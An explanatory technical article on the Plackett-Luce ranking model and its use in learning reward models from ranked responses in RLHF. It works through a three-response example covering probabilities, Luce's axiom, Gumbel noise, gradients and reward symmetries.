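# The Plackett-Luce model in reinforcement learning from preferences

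## Learning a reward from comparisons of responses

The Plackett-Luce model is a probability distribution over rankings. It gives each item in a set a positive number, its worth, and treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best item first, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an item's chance of being chosen is proportional to its worth. The model is useful in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models on judgements of their answers. A judge may rank several answers to one question, and the developer has to decide how to learn from that ranking. Most RLHF work uses the simpler Bradley-Terry model, which compares two answers at a time. Plackett-Luce extends it to rankings of more than two.

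### From a prompt to a trained policy

A language model takes a prompt $x$ as input and produces a complete response $y$. It builds the response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so two runs on the same prompt tend to give different responses. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities. A language model viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy.

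Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn more reward, where the reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores a response to a prompt. For a simulated walking robot, an engineer can write the reward formula by hand, adding terms for survival and forward movement and subtracting a penalty for effort. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many real tasks come only with a description of what people want, and that a badly written formula can lead to behaviour that scores well but misses the purpose. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, describes preferences as the fallback when there is no right answer to check against.

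The usual pipeline took its current form with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the imitating model produced several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked them, and the team fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Third, the team trained the policy by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The policy started from the imitating model, which also served as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a penalty kept the policy from drifting far from that model. Contractors preferred the answers of an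 InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Many teams now use a language model instead of people to compare the responses, partly because human preference data is expensive and slow to obtain. The mathematics is the same in either case.

### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked judges for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. The judges watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that scoring text was also difficult. In early trials people could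 not make fine numerical distinctions reliably, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against numerical rewards with no human inconsistency in either. They fitted one reward predictor to the true reward of each clip and another to the comparisons those rewards implied. The comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, so human inconsistency doesn't explain the whole advantage there. The scale of the rewards probably varied so widely that the numbers were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than a sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

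*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports results from two AI judges on 300 situations, each with six candidate pieces of advice. When the judges scored the candidates separately, they agreed on which of two was better 74.6% of the time. When they compared each candidate with a human reference answer, in both orders, agreement rose to 87.7%. Separate scoring would have needed about seven calls to the judge per candidate to be as reliable as 1.6 calls' worth of comparisons. Accuracy improved less than agreement did. Comparisons matched the majority view of human rankers 73% of the time, while separate scores matched it between 63% and 69% of the time. Separate scores were also considerably more reliable when the judges assessed general quality than when they assessed the traits the study targeted.

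Comparisons also have faults. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, comparing two responses side by side magnifies minor differences in tone or style and gives more influence to a judge's preference for the longer response or the one shown first. Judgements can also be inconsistent, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which cannot happen with separate scores. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, so a response can be chosen even when all of them are wrong. A rating on a fixed scale might record that they are wrong. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a simple setting in which, for a fixed budget, collecting both ratings and comparisons gives more accurate scores than collecting either alone.

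Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains language models on preferences trains on comparisons and keeps any ratings as supplementary data.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Judges often disagree about which response is best. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another on about 60% of questions, where guessing would give 25%. A rule that the response with the higher reward always wins cannot account for this disagreement, so the pipeline needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities of choice.

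The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the standard rule for two items. Give each response a worth equal to the exponential of its reward, $w = e^{r}$, which is positive whatever the reward. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is then A's share of the total worth:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

In an example like those in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, a prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and response B says something vague about light and the atmosphere. If A has worth 4 and B has worth 2, the model gives a probability of $4/(4+2) = 2/3$ that a judge prefers A, and $1/3$ that the judge prefers B. Worths of 40 and 20 would give the same probabilities, since only the ratio matters.

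Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ puts the formula in the form that most papers use:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 1/2 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. In the example, the rewards are the natural logarithms $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so their difference is 0.69 and $\sigma(0.69)$ is again 2/3. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, which here are two to one. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

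With more than two responses on offer, the same idea of shares gives the softmax. The softmax takes a list of rewards and returns a list of probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(\text{judge picks } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Four responses with worths 4, 2, 1 and 1 have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of coming first. For two responses, the softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula.

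### Fitting the reward

Training infers unknown rewards from recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Suppose three judges look at the two answers about the sky, and two prefer A while one prefers B. If $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers A, these three votes have probability $p \times p \times (1-p)$. That product is largest at $p = 2/3$, so maximum likelihood sets the reward of A above the reward of B by $\log 2$.

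A real dataset has thousands of prompts and few votes on any one pair, so a single network has to predict all the rewards at once. Developers build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which would produce probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. They then adjust its parameters to minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the data. If $y_+$ is the response that the judge preferred and $y_-$ the one that lost, this logistic loss is

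$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. In the example a vote for A costs $-\log(2/3) \approx 0.41$ and a vote for B costs $-\log(1/3) \approx 1.10$, so the less expected vote is the more expensive one. It also has more pull. Each vote pushes the two rewards apart, in its own direction, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite vote. At worths of 4 and 2, a vote for A widens the gap with force 1/3 and a vote for B narrows it with force 2/3. Two votes for A and one for B cancel exactly, and the fit comes to rest.

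InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements were in the training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with each other. For contractors whose judgements were not in the training data, they were right 69.6% of the time. That is respectable for such a simple formula. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it has some obvious limitations. It uses one number to represent accuracy, tone, length and everything else that influenced the judge. It cannot reproduce circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but tired people make mistakes even on easy questions, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random.

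### What the policy is trained to do

A reward model is trained on a limited sample of responses, so its scores mean little for text unlike anything in that sample. A policy trained only to maximize its average reward will find such text. Ziegler and colleagues expected this in their task of continuing a story in a cheerful style, where an unconstrained policy would drift into incoherent sentences that the reward function still rated as positive.

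The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of prompts, training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

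The first term is the expected reward: draw a prompt, let the policy answer it, score the answer, and average over many such draws. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which the objective averages over prompts too:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

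The divergence is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy considers unlikely. The developer picks the positive coefficient $\beta$, which sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

The two answers about the sky illustrate the trade-off between expected reward and divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer probability 1/2, for an expected reward of 1.04. A policy that always gives answer A has an expected reward of 1.39, but its divergence from the reference is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\beta = 1$, subtracting the penalty leaves a total of 0.69, which is worse than not training at all. A policy that gives A three times in four has an expected reward of 1.21 and a penalty of 0.13, for a total of 1.08, slightly better than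 the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is much smaller, and always giving A is the best of the three policies, with a total of 1.32. The best policy for a given $\beta$ has an exact formula, which matters later for how Plackett-Luce rewards affect a policy.

The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their judges assessed only style. The objective calls for reinforcement learning because a response is a string of discrete tokens, and a developer cannot simply differentiate through sampling them. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and shifts the policy in small steps toward those that scored better than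 expected.

### More than two responses

Everything above uses pairs, but a judge who has read a long prompt can compare more than two responses to it. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues showed their judges four responses, asked for the best one, and fitted the reward with the softmax. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and the team fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all of them. However, the pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. It stopped overfitting when the team put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step.

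When a judge has ranked $K$ responses from a policy, a developer can use the Plackett-Luce model as a model of the judge and fit a reward from it. The developer can also use it as a loss that trains the policy directly on rankings, which extends direct preference optimization (DPO). During reinforcement learning, the model can supply the weights for groups of responses that the policy samples.

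## How the Plackett-Luce model gives a ranking its probability

### Choosing the best response left

Suppose the prompt about the blue sky has a third answer, C, which is only the claim that the sky has always been blue. C has a worth of 1. The good explanation A and the vague answer B keep their worths of 4 and 2, so the rewards for A, B and C are 1.386, 0.693 and 0. The example from here on uses these three responses.

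The total worth is 7, so under the Plackett-Luce model A comes first with probability 4/7. If it does, the judge then chooses between B and C, whose worths add up to 3, and picks B with probability 2/3. C is then the only response left, so it comes last with probability 1. The ranking ABC therefore has probability $4/7 \times 2/3 \times 1 = 8/21$, or about 0.381.

For $K$ responses, number them by their place in the ranking, so that $y_1$ came first and $y_K$ last. Write $w_k$ and $r_k$ for the worth and the reward of the response in place $k$. The probability of the ranking is a product with one factor for each choice:

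$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{w_k + w_{k+1} + \dots + w_K} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Each factor is a softmax over the responses still available. The last factor always equals 1. The example has six possible rankings:

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 4/7 | 1/3 | 0.190 |
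| BAC | 2/7 | 4/5 | 0.229 |
| BCA | 2/7 | 1/5 | 0.057 |
| CAB | 1/7 | 4/6 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 1/7 | 2/6 | 0.048 |

The most probable ranking lists the responses in order of worth, but its probability is only 38%, so a judge who follows the model returns a different order more often than not. Throughout the table, swapping two responses raises a ranking's probability whenever the one of lower worth was above the one of higher worth, a pattern that Marden (2017) describes in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*. For instance, swapping A and B in BCA gives ACB and raises the probability from 0.057 to 0.190.

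### Luce's choice axiom

The usual justification for making choice probabilities proportional to worth is an assumption that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, now known as the choice axiom and also commonly called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are on offer. When a judge sees only A and B, the odds are two to one in favor of A. When C is also on offer, A has probability 4/7 and B has 2/7, so the odds between them are still two to one.

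Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give the axiom in Luce's own form and prove that it is equivalent to the statement about odds. Let $p(a, S)$ be the probability of choosing $a$ from the set $S$, and let $T$ be a smaller set inside $S$ that contains $a$. Then

$$p(a, S) = p(a, T)\; p(T, S)$$

where $p(T,S)$ is the probability that the choice from $S$ is some member of $T$. In the example, the chance that A is the best of three is the chance that the best is either A or B, which is 6/7, times the chance that A beats B, which is 2/3. The product is 4/7, as it should be.

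The axiom implies that each item has a worth, provided that every item has some chance of being chosen over every other. Any one item can serve as the reference, with worth 1. The worth of each other item is its odds of being chosen over the reference when a judge sees only those two. By the axiom, these odds stay the same in any larger set, so each item's probability there is its worth times the reference item's probability. Since the probabilities must add up to one, each item's probability is its worth divided by the total worth of the set. In the example, C is the reference, and A and B have worths of 4 and 2 because their odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1 over C.

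Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also work out what the axiom permits when some items have no chance of being chosen. The judge then behaves as if using a fixed order of preference to rule out all but the items tied for best, then choosing among those in proportion to their worths. This case does not arise with reward models, because the exponential of a reward is always positive, so every ranking has some probability.

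### From choices to rankings

A rule for picking the best item does not determine the probability of each ranking. Marden describes another procedure, based on a 1957 proposal by Mallows. The judge compares every pair separately with Bradley-Terry probabilities, reports a ranking if the results are consistent, and starts again if they are circular. With worths of 4, 2 and 1, this procedure gives ABC a probability of 0.432, compared with 0.381 under Plackett-Luce. Discarding circular results favours the stronger response, so A is above B in 70% of the finished rankings, although A wins only 67% of the separate comparisons between them.

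Luce therefore needed a second assumption, the ranking postulate, under which a judge builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing among the items left. Together, the choice axiom and the ranking postulate give the Plackett-Luce formula. *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* (Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, 2020) derives the formula from a single condition on rankings. When the items are split into an upper and a lower group, the event that the whole upper group finished ahead, in some particular order, must be independent of the order within the lower group. In the example, B beats C with probability 2/3 whether or not A came first. The condition concerns only what happened higher up in the ranking, so it does not cover the case where A is known to have come last, in which B beats C with probability only 6/11.

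The statistician Robin Plackett started from rankings. In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), he defined a family of distributions over all the orders of a set of objects and applied it to data that included election votes. There are $K!$ possible orders of $K$ items, so an unrestricted distribution over them has $K! - 1$ free parameters, which is 5 for three items and 362,879 for nine. The model now named after Plackett is the simplest in the family after the one that makes all orders equally likely, and it has only $K - 1$ free parameters.

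Marden explains the model with a horse race. If one horse has twice another's chance of winning, it also has twice the other's chance of coming second once some third horse has won, and the same ratio holds for each later place while both horses remain. More elaborate models in the family let pairs of horses interact, so the chance of two particular horses finishing first and second need not follow from their separate chances of winning. With enough interactions, the family can reproduce any distribution over rankings, but this requires estimating all the interaction parameters.

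### Pairs and smaller sets

With two responses, the product reduces to $w_1/(w_1 + w_2)$, the Bradley-Terry formula. The two models also give the same probability for the order of any pair within a longer ranking. Three of the six rankings place A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. Their probabilities are 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21, which add up to 14/21, or 2/3. This is also the probability that A beats B when a judge sees only those two.

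Mallows's procedure fails this test, so the agreement is a real restriction on a model. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, shows how strong it is. Suppose that judges rank three responses by independent successive choices, and that A has the same chance of beating B whether or not C is in the ranking. A finishes above B in two ways: A comes first, or C comes first and A wins the choice that remains. So

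$$P(A \succ B) = P(A \text{ first}) + P(C \text{ first})\; P(A \succ B)$$

and solving for the unknown gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{P(A \text{ first})}{P(A \text{ first}) + P(B \text{ first})}$$

This is the choice axiom for three items. Anyone who wants both successive choices and consistent pairs has to accept the axiom too.

The same consistency holds for larger sets. If any responses are deleted from a Plackett-Luce ranking, the order of the rest follows a Plackett-Luce model with the same worths. This is because whenever the judge picks one of the remaining responses, the odds among those not yet picked are the ratios of their worths, regardless of which deleted responses were also available. A developer can therefore fit one reward to a combination of rankings of four responses, rankings of nine, and pairs. A reward learned from rankings also gives a probability for any pair without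 further adjustment.

### Noisy rewards

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different account of judgement, in which each item makes a random impression on the judge, who picks the item with the strongest one. In terms of rewards, the judge perceives the reward of response $i$ as $r_i + g_i$, where $g_i$ is random noise, and ranks the responses by these totals from highest to lowest. Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed.

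If the noise instead follows the Gumbel distribution, independently for each response, the sorted order follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021) state this result for whole rankings in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* and use it to speed up their calculations. The Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a standard Gumbel number falls below $z$ is $e^{-e^{-z}}$. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows the logistic curve $\sigma$, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs.

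Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with discovering that Gumbel noise reproduces the choice axiom, and examines whether other noise does too. For pairs, other distributions give exactly the same probabilities. Once judges also choose among three items, only Gumbel noise reproduces the axiom, provided that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. Therefore, no amount of data on pairs can establish that the noise is Gumbel.

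Yellott also derives the Gumbel distribution from a weaker assumption than the choice axiom. When someone chooses one drink from coffee, tea and milk, the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same if there are instead several identical cups of each drink, with the same number of each. In Thurstone's account, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The assumption doesn't cover the harder case in which only one option has copies.

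The choice of noise may matter little in practice. A table in Luce's 1959 book shows that, for pairs, normal noise gives almost the same predictions as the choice axiom. Marden conjectures that any reasonable noise also gives roughly the same choice probabilities for larger sets, and suggests using the version that is easiest to compute, probably the Gumbel one. The evidence for this conjecture comes from calculations on pairs, where agreement is easiest to get.

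### A race between clocks

The Gumbel result is easier to understand as a race in which each response has a clock that rings once, at a random time. In any short interval, a clock that has not yet rung rings with a probability proportional to the worth of its response. The waiting times therefore follow exponential distributions with rates equal to the worths. At rates of 4, 2 and 1 per minute, the clocks for A, B and C ring after 15, 30 and 60 seconds on average.

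A's clock contributes 4 of the 7 units of total rate, so it rings first with probability 4/7. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so a clock that has been silent for a minute is no closer to ringing than a new one. When A's clock rings, the wait for B and C effectively starts again, and B's clock rings next with probability 2/3. The order in which the clocks ring therefore follows the Plackett-Luce model.

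Logarithms connect the clocks to the noisy rewards. A waiting time with rate $w$ is a waiting time $E$ with rate 1 divided by $w$, so its negative logarithm is

$$-\log\left(\frac{E}{w}\right) = \log w - \log E = r - \log E$$

The term $-\log E$ has the standard Gumbel distribution. Sorting the clocks from earliest to latest gives the same ranking as sorting them from highest to lowest noisy reward.

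In Thurstone's account, the judge forms one impression of each response and sorts the responses once. A judge who instead chooses stage by stage might form fresh impressions at every stage. Under most kinds of noise, these two judges would give a ranking different probabilities, but under Gumbel noise the probabilities are equal. Marden is inclined to regard this as "a bit of a fluke", but the exponential distribution's lack of memory explains it. Forming fresh impressions amounts to restarting the remaining clocks after each ring, which does not change the ranking's probability.

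The rates need not stay constant over time. If every clock speeds up or slows down by the same factor at the same moment, the order of ringing keeps the same distribution. Statisticians know this more general race as the Cox proportional hazards model, published in 1972 and widely used to study survival times. The hazard of an event is the rate at which it occurs at time $t$, given that it hasn't occurred yet. In Cox's model the hazard for item $i$ is

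$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{r_i}$$

where $\lambda_0(t)$ is a baseline that all items share. When a statistician computes the probability that a given item comes next, the baseline appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. The Plackett-Luce formula remains. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, drew attention to this link and argued that developers of reward models had mostly overlooked it. Nagpal calls the random quantity a utility, but in the formula the item with the smallest value comes first, so it behaves as a waiting time.

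Under proportional hazards, if A's clock is more likely than B's to ring within one minute, it is more likely to ring within any other period, so the two distributions never cross. A response that some judges love and others hate can break this pattern when it competes with one that everybody finds acceptable. Nagpal concludes that the model will probably misestimate preferences on polarizing subjects, but the argument is theoretical and Nagpal does not measure the error. Proportional hazards are sufficient but not necessary for Plackett-Luce rankings, because a judge who chooses stage by stage produces the same rankings without any waiting times. Nagpal suggests that developers who also have absolute ratings could use them to estimate the baseline, and so recover how good a response is as well as where it ranks.

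### Drawing rankings quickly

The Gumbel account also gives a way to draw random rankings. For each response, we draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute $g = -\log(-\log u)$, which has the Gumbel distribution, and add $g$ to the reward. We then sort the responses from highest total to lowest. If the draws for A, B and C are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, the values of $g$ are −0.186, 1.500 and 0.367. The totals are 1.201, 2.193 and 0.367, so the ranking is BAC.

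Choosing stage by stage produces rankings with the same probabilities as the Gumbel method, but a program has to recompute the choice probabilities after every pick. Drawing a ranking with the Gumbel method takes about as much computation as a sort, according to *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021). The difference is negligible for nine responses but matters more in web search, where programs rank large collections of documents. According to *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026), policies that produce random rankings in that field are generally Plackett-Luce models, so the distribution there describes the ranking system rather than a judge.

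*PLR* (2026) uses the recipe to search for a good order for the worked examples in a prompt. The method draws many orders from a Plackett-Luce model, scores them, keeps the best, fits a new model to those, and repeats.

A program that needs only the top $k$ items can stop once it has found the $k$ highest noisy scores. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that these items form a random sample without repeats, and that one set of noisy scores is enough for all $k$ picks. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) extends the method to draw several different sequences from a model without listing every possible sequence, since the number of sequences can grow exponentially with length.

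### The likelihood and its gradient

Maximum likelihood works for rankings as it does for pairs. For one ranking, the logarithm of the probability, or log-likelihood, turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\, r_k - \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j} \Big]$$

At the example's rewards, the ranking ABC costs $-\log 0.381 \approx 0.97$ and the reverse ranking CBA costs 3.04.

The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, which means that on a straight path between any two sets of rewards, it never dips below the line joining its values at the ends. An algorithm that keeps increasing it therefore cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Each stage of the sum is a reward $r_k$ minus a logarithm. If each reward $r_j$ changes at a steady speed $d_j$, the term $r_k$ has no curvature, and the curvature of the logarithm equals the variance of $d_j$ when the response $j$ is drawn with the choice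 probabilities of that stage. A variance is never negative, so subtracting the logarithm gives each stage, and therefore the whole sum, a curvature of zero or less. If only A's reward changes in the ranking ABC, at speed 1, the first stage contributes a curvature of $-4/7 \times 3/7 \approx -0.24$ and the later stages contribute nothing, because A is no longer among the choices.

Concavity does not guarantee that a best set of rewards exists. Given only the ranking ABC, the likelihood keeps rising as the gaps between the rewards grow, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. It has a maximum only if other rankings disagree with this one, as the dissenting vote did in the earlier example with three judges. The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, but generally not in the parameters of a neural network that computes them.

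The gradient gives the direction and force with which a ranking pushes each reward. Differentiating the sum for the response in place $m$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial r_m} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{e^{r_m}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The 1 comes from the stage at which the judge picked the response. The sum adds up the response's choice probabilities over all the stages at which it was still available, including the one at which the judge picked it. For the ranking ABC:

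| Response | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/7 | – | – | 1 − 4/7 = +0.429 |
| B | 2/7 | 2/3 | – | 1 − 2/7 − 2/3 = +0.048 |
| C | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 − 1/7 − 1/3 − 1 = −0.476 |

The ranking raises A's reward, lowers C's, and barely changes B's, because losing the first choice lowers B's reward by 0.286 and winning the second raises it by 0.333. The changes to the three rewards add up to zero, so a ranking changes the rewards only relative to one another. An unlikely ranking changes them more. For example, CBA would raise C's reward by 0.857 and B's by 0.381, and lower A's by 1.238.

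With two responses, the gradient for the winner's reward equals the probability the model gave to the other response winning, as in the Bradley-Terry fit. If the rewards can vary independently, a fit to many rankings stops changing when the number of stages each response has won equals its expected number under the model.

### When the judge ranks only the top

Judges sometimes rank only the best $k$ responses and leave the rest unsorted. The probability of such a partial ranking is the product of the first $k$ factors, a formula that *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* gives for incomplete rankings. The remaining factors drop out because the probabilities of all possible orders of the rest add up to one. If a judge says only that A is best, the probability of that report is 4/7, the sum of the probabilities of ABC and ACB. The best-of-four questions that Ziegler and colleagues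 used are the case $k = 1$. A ranking of the top two of nine responses has two factors, with nine worths in the first denominator and eight in the second.

Responses that the judge leaves unranked stay in the denominators, so they still affect the fit. When the judge names only A as the best, the gradient is +0.429 for A, −0.286 for B and −0.143 for C. If the judge also ranks B ahead of C, giving the full ranking ABC, A's gradient stays the same, B's becomes slightly positive, and C's becomes more than three times as negative.

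Each denominator must contain exactly the responses the judge could have picked. If the judge saw all three responses and picked A, the probability of that choice is 4/7, but if the judge saw only A and B, it is 2/3. The likelihood therefore can't be computed from a dataset that records only the winner and not the other responses the judge saw.

The first factors of the product give the probability of a partial ranking only if it lists the top responses in order, starting with the best. If a judge reports only that C is the worst, the developer has to add the probabilities of the two rankings that end in C, ABC and BAC, which gives 0.610. With nine responses, the sum would have 40,320 terms.

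## Symmetries of the model, and the one it lacks

A symmetry of a probability model is a change that leaves every probability the same. The probabilities in the Plackett-Luce model stay the same when a developer lists the responses in a different order or adds the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. Multiplying the rewards changes the probabilities. Having the judge rank from the worst response up also changes them, unless there are only two responses or all of them are equally good.

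### Listing the responses in another order

Suppose a developer swaps the names of A and C, so that the good explanation of the blue sky, with its worth of 4, is now C. The ranking ABC becomes CBA, and its probability is still 8/21. This holds for any relabelling, because each factor is the worth of the chosen response divided by the total worth of those still available, and a total does not depend on the order of its terms. The reward model has the same symmetry, since it scores each response independently of the others.

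Real judges are less consistent. AI judges, for instance, tend to favour the response they see first. Suppose that coming first doubles a response's odds. A judge who would otherwise favour A over B at two-to-one odds then prefers A with probability 4/5 when A comes first and 1/2 when B does. If the developer shuffles the order at random, A wins 65% of the time instead of 67%, and the fitted gap in reward is 0.62 instead of 0.69. Shuffling stops position from favouring either response, but it makes their rewards look slightly closer than they are. A developer who records the positions can instead add a position term to each reward during fitting and drop it afterwards.

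### Adding a constant to the rewards

Add the same number $c$ to the reward of every response to a prompt. Each factor in the ranking probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{r_k + c}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{r_k}}{e^c \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}} = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

so no ranking probability changes. This is the shift symmetry. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) states it in terms of worths, which the developer can multiply by any positive constant.

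The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because a judge only ranks responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use this freedom in DPO, where it lets a normalising constant cancel. Their Definition 1 calls two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

for some function $f$ of the prompt alone. Their Lemma 1 states that equivalent reward functions give the same distribution over rankings under Plackett-Luce, and therefore under Bradley-Terry. The cancellation above proves it, with $c = f(x)$.

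Equivalent reward functions also lead to the same optimal policy when the objective is expected reward minus the KL penalty (Lemma 2). Adding $f(x)$ to the reward raises every policy's expected reward on prompt $x$ by exactly $f(x)$, because the policy's response probabilities add up to one. The penalty does not depend on the reward, so the total changes by the same amount for every policy and the best policy remains the best. In the earlier example with two answers and $\beta = 1$, the three policies had totals of 1.04, 0.69 and 1.08. Adding 10 to both rewards makes these 11.04, 10.69 and 11.08.

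The lemma concerns only the best policy, so training may still be harder with one equivalent reward than with another. Rafailov and colleagues note that gradient estimates in algorithms such as PPO can vary so much that learning becomes unstable, unless the developer subtracts a suitable baseline for each prompt.

### What rankings reveal about the reward

The converse of Lemma 1 is also true. The difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds between the two responses, so reward functions that give the same probabilities must agree on every difference. They can differ only by a constant for each prompt. Even unlimited rankings would determine the rewards only up to that constant, so the rewards are not fully identifiable.

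A developer who wants unique values must add a constraint. A common choice is to make the rewards for each prompt average zero, which turns 1.386, 0.693 and 0 into 0.693, 0 and −0.693. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier RLHF projects normalised their rewards this way to reduce variance. Another choice is to make the worths add up to one, so that they equal the chances of coming first, which here are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. *Preselection Bandits* (2019), a study of algorithms that learn which options to offer a user, also normalises the worths to make the model identifiable, and notes that this makes each option's score easier to interpret. Such constraints don't change the ranking probabilities.

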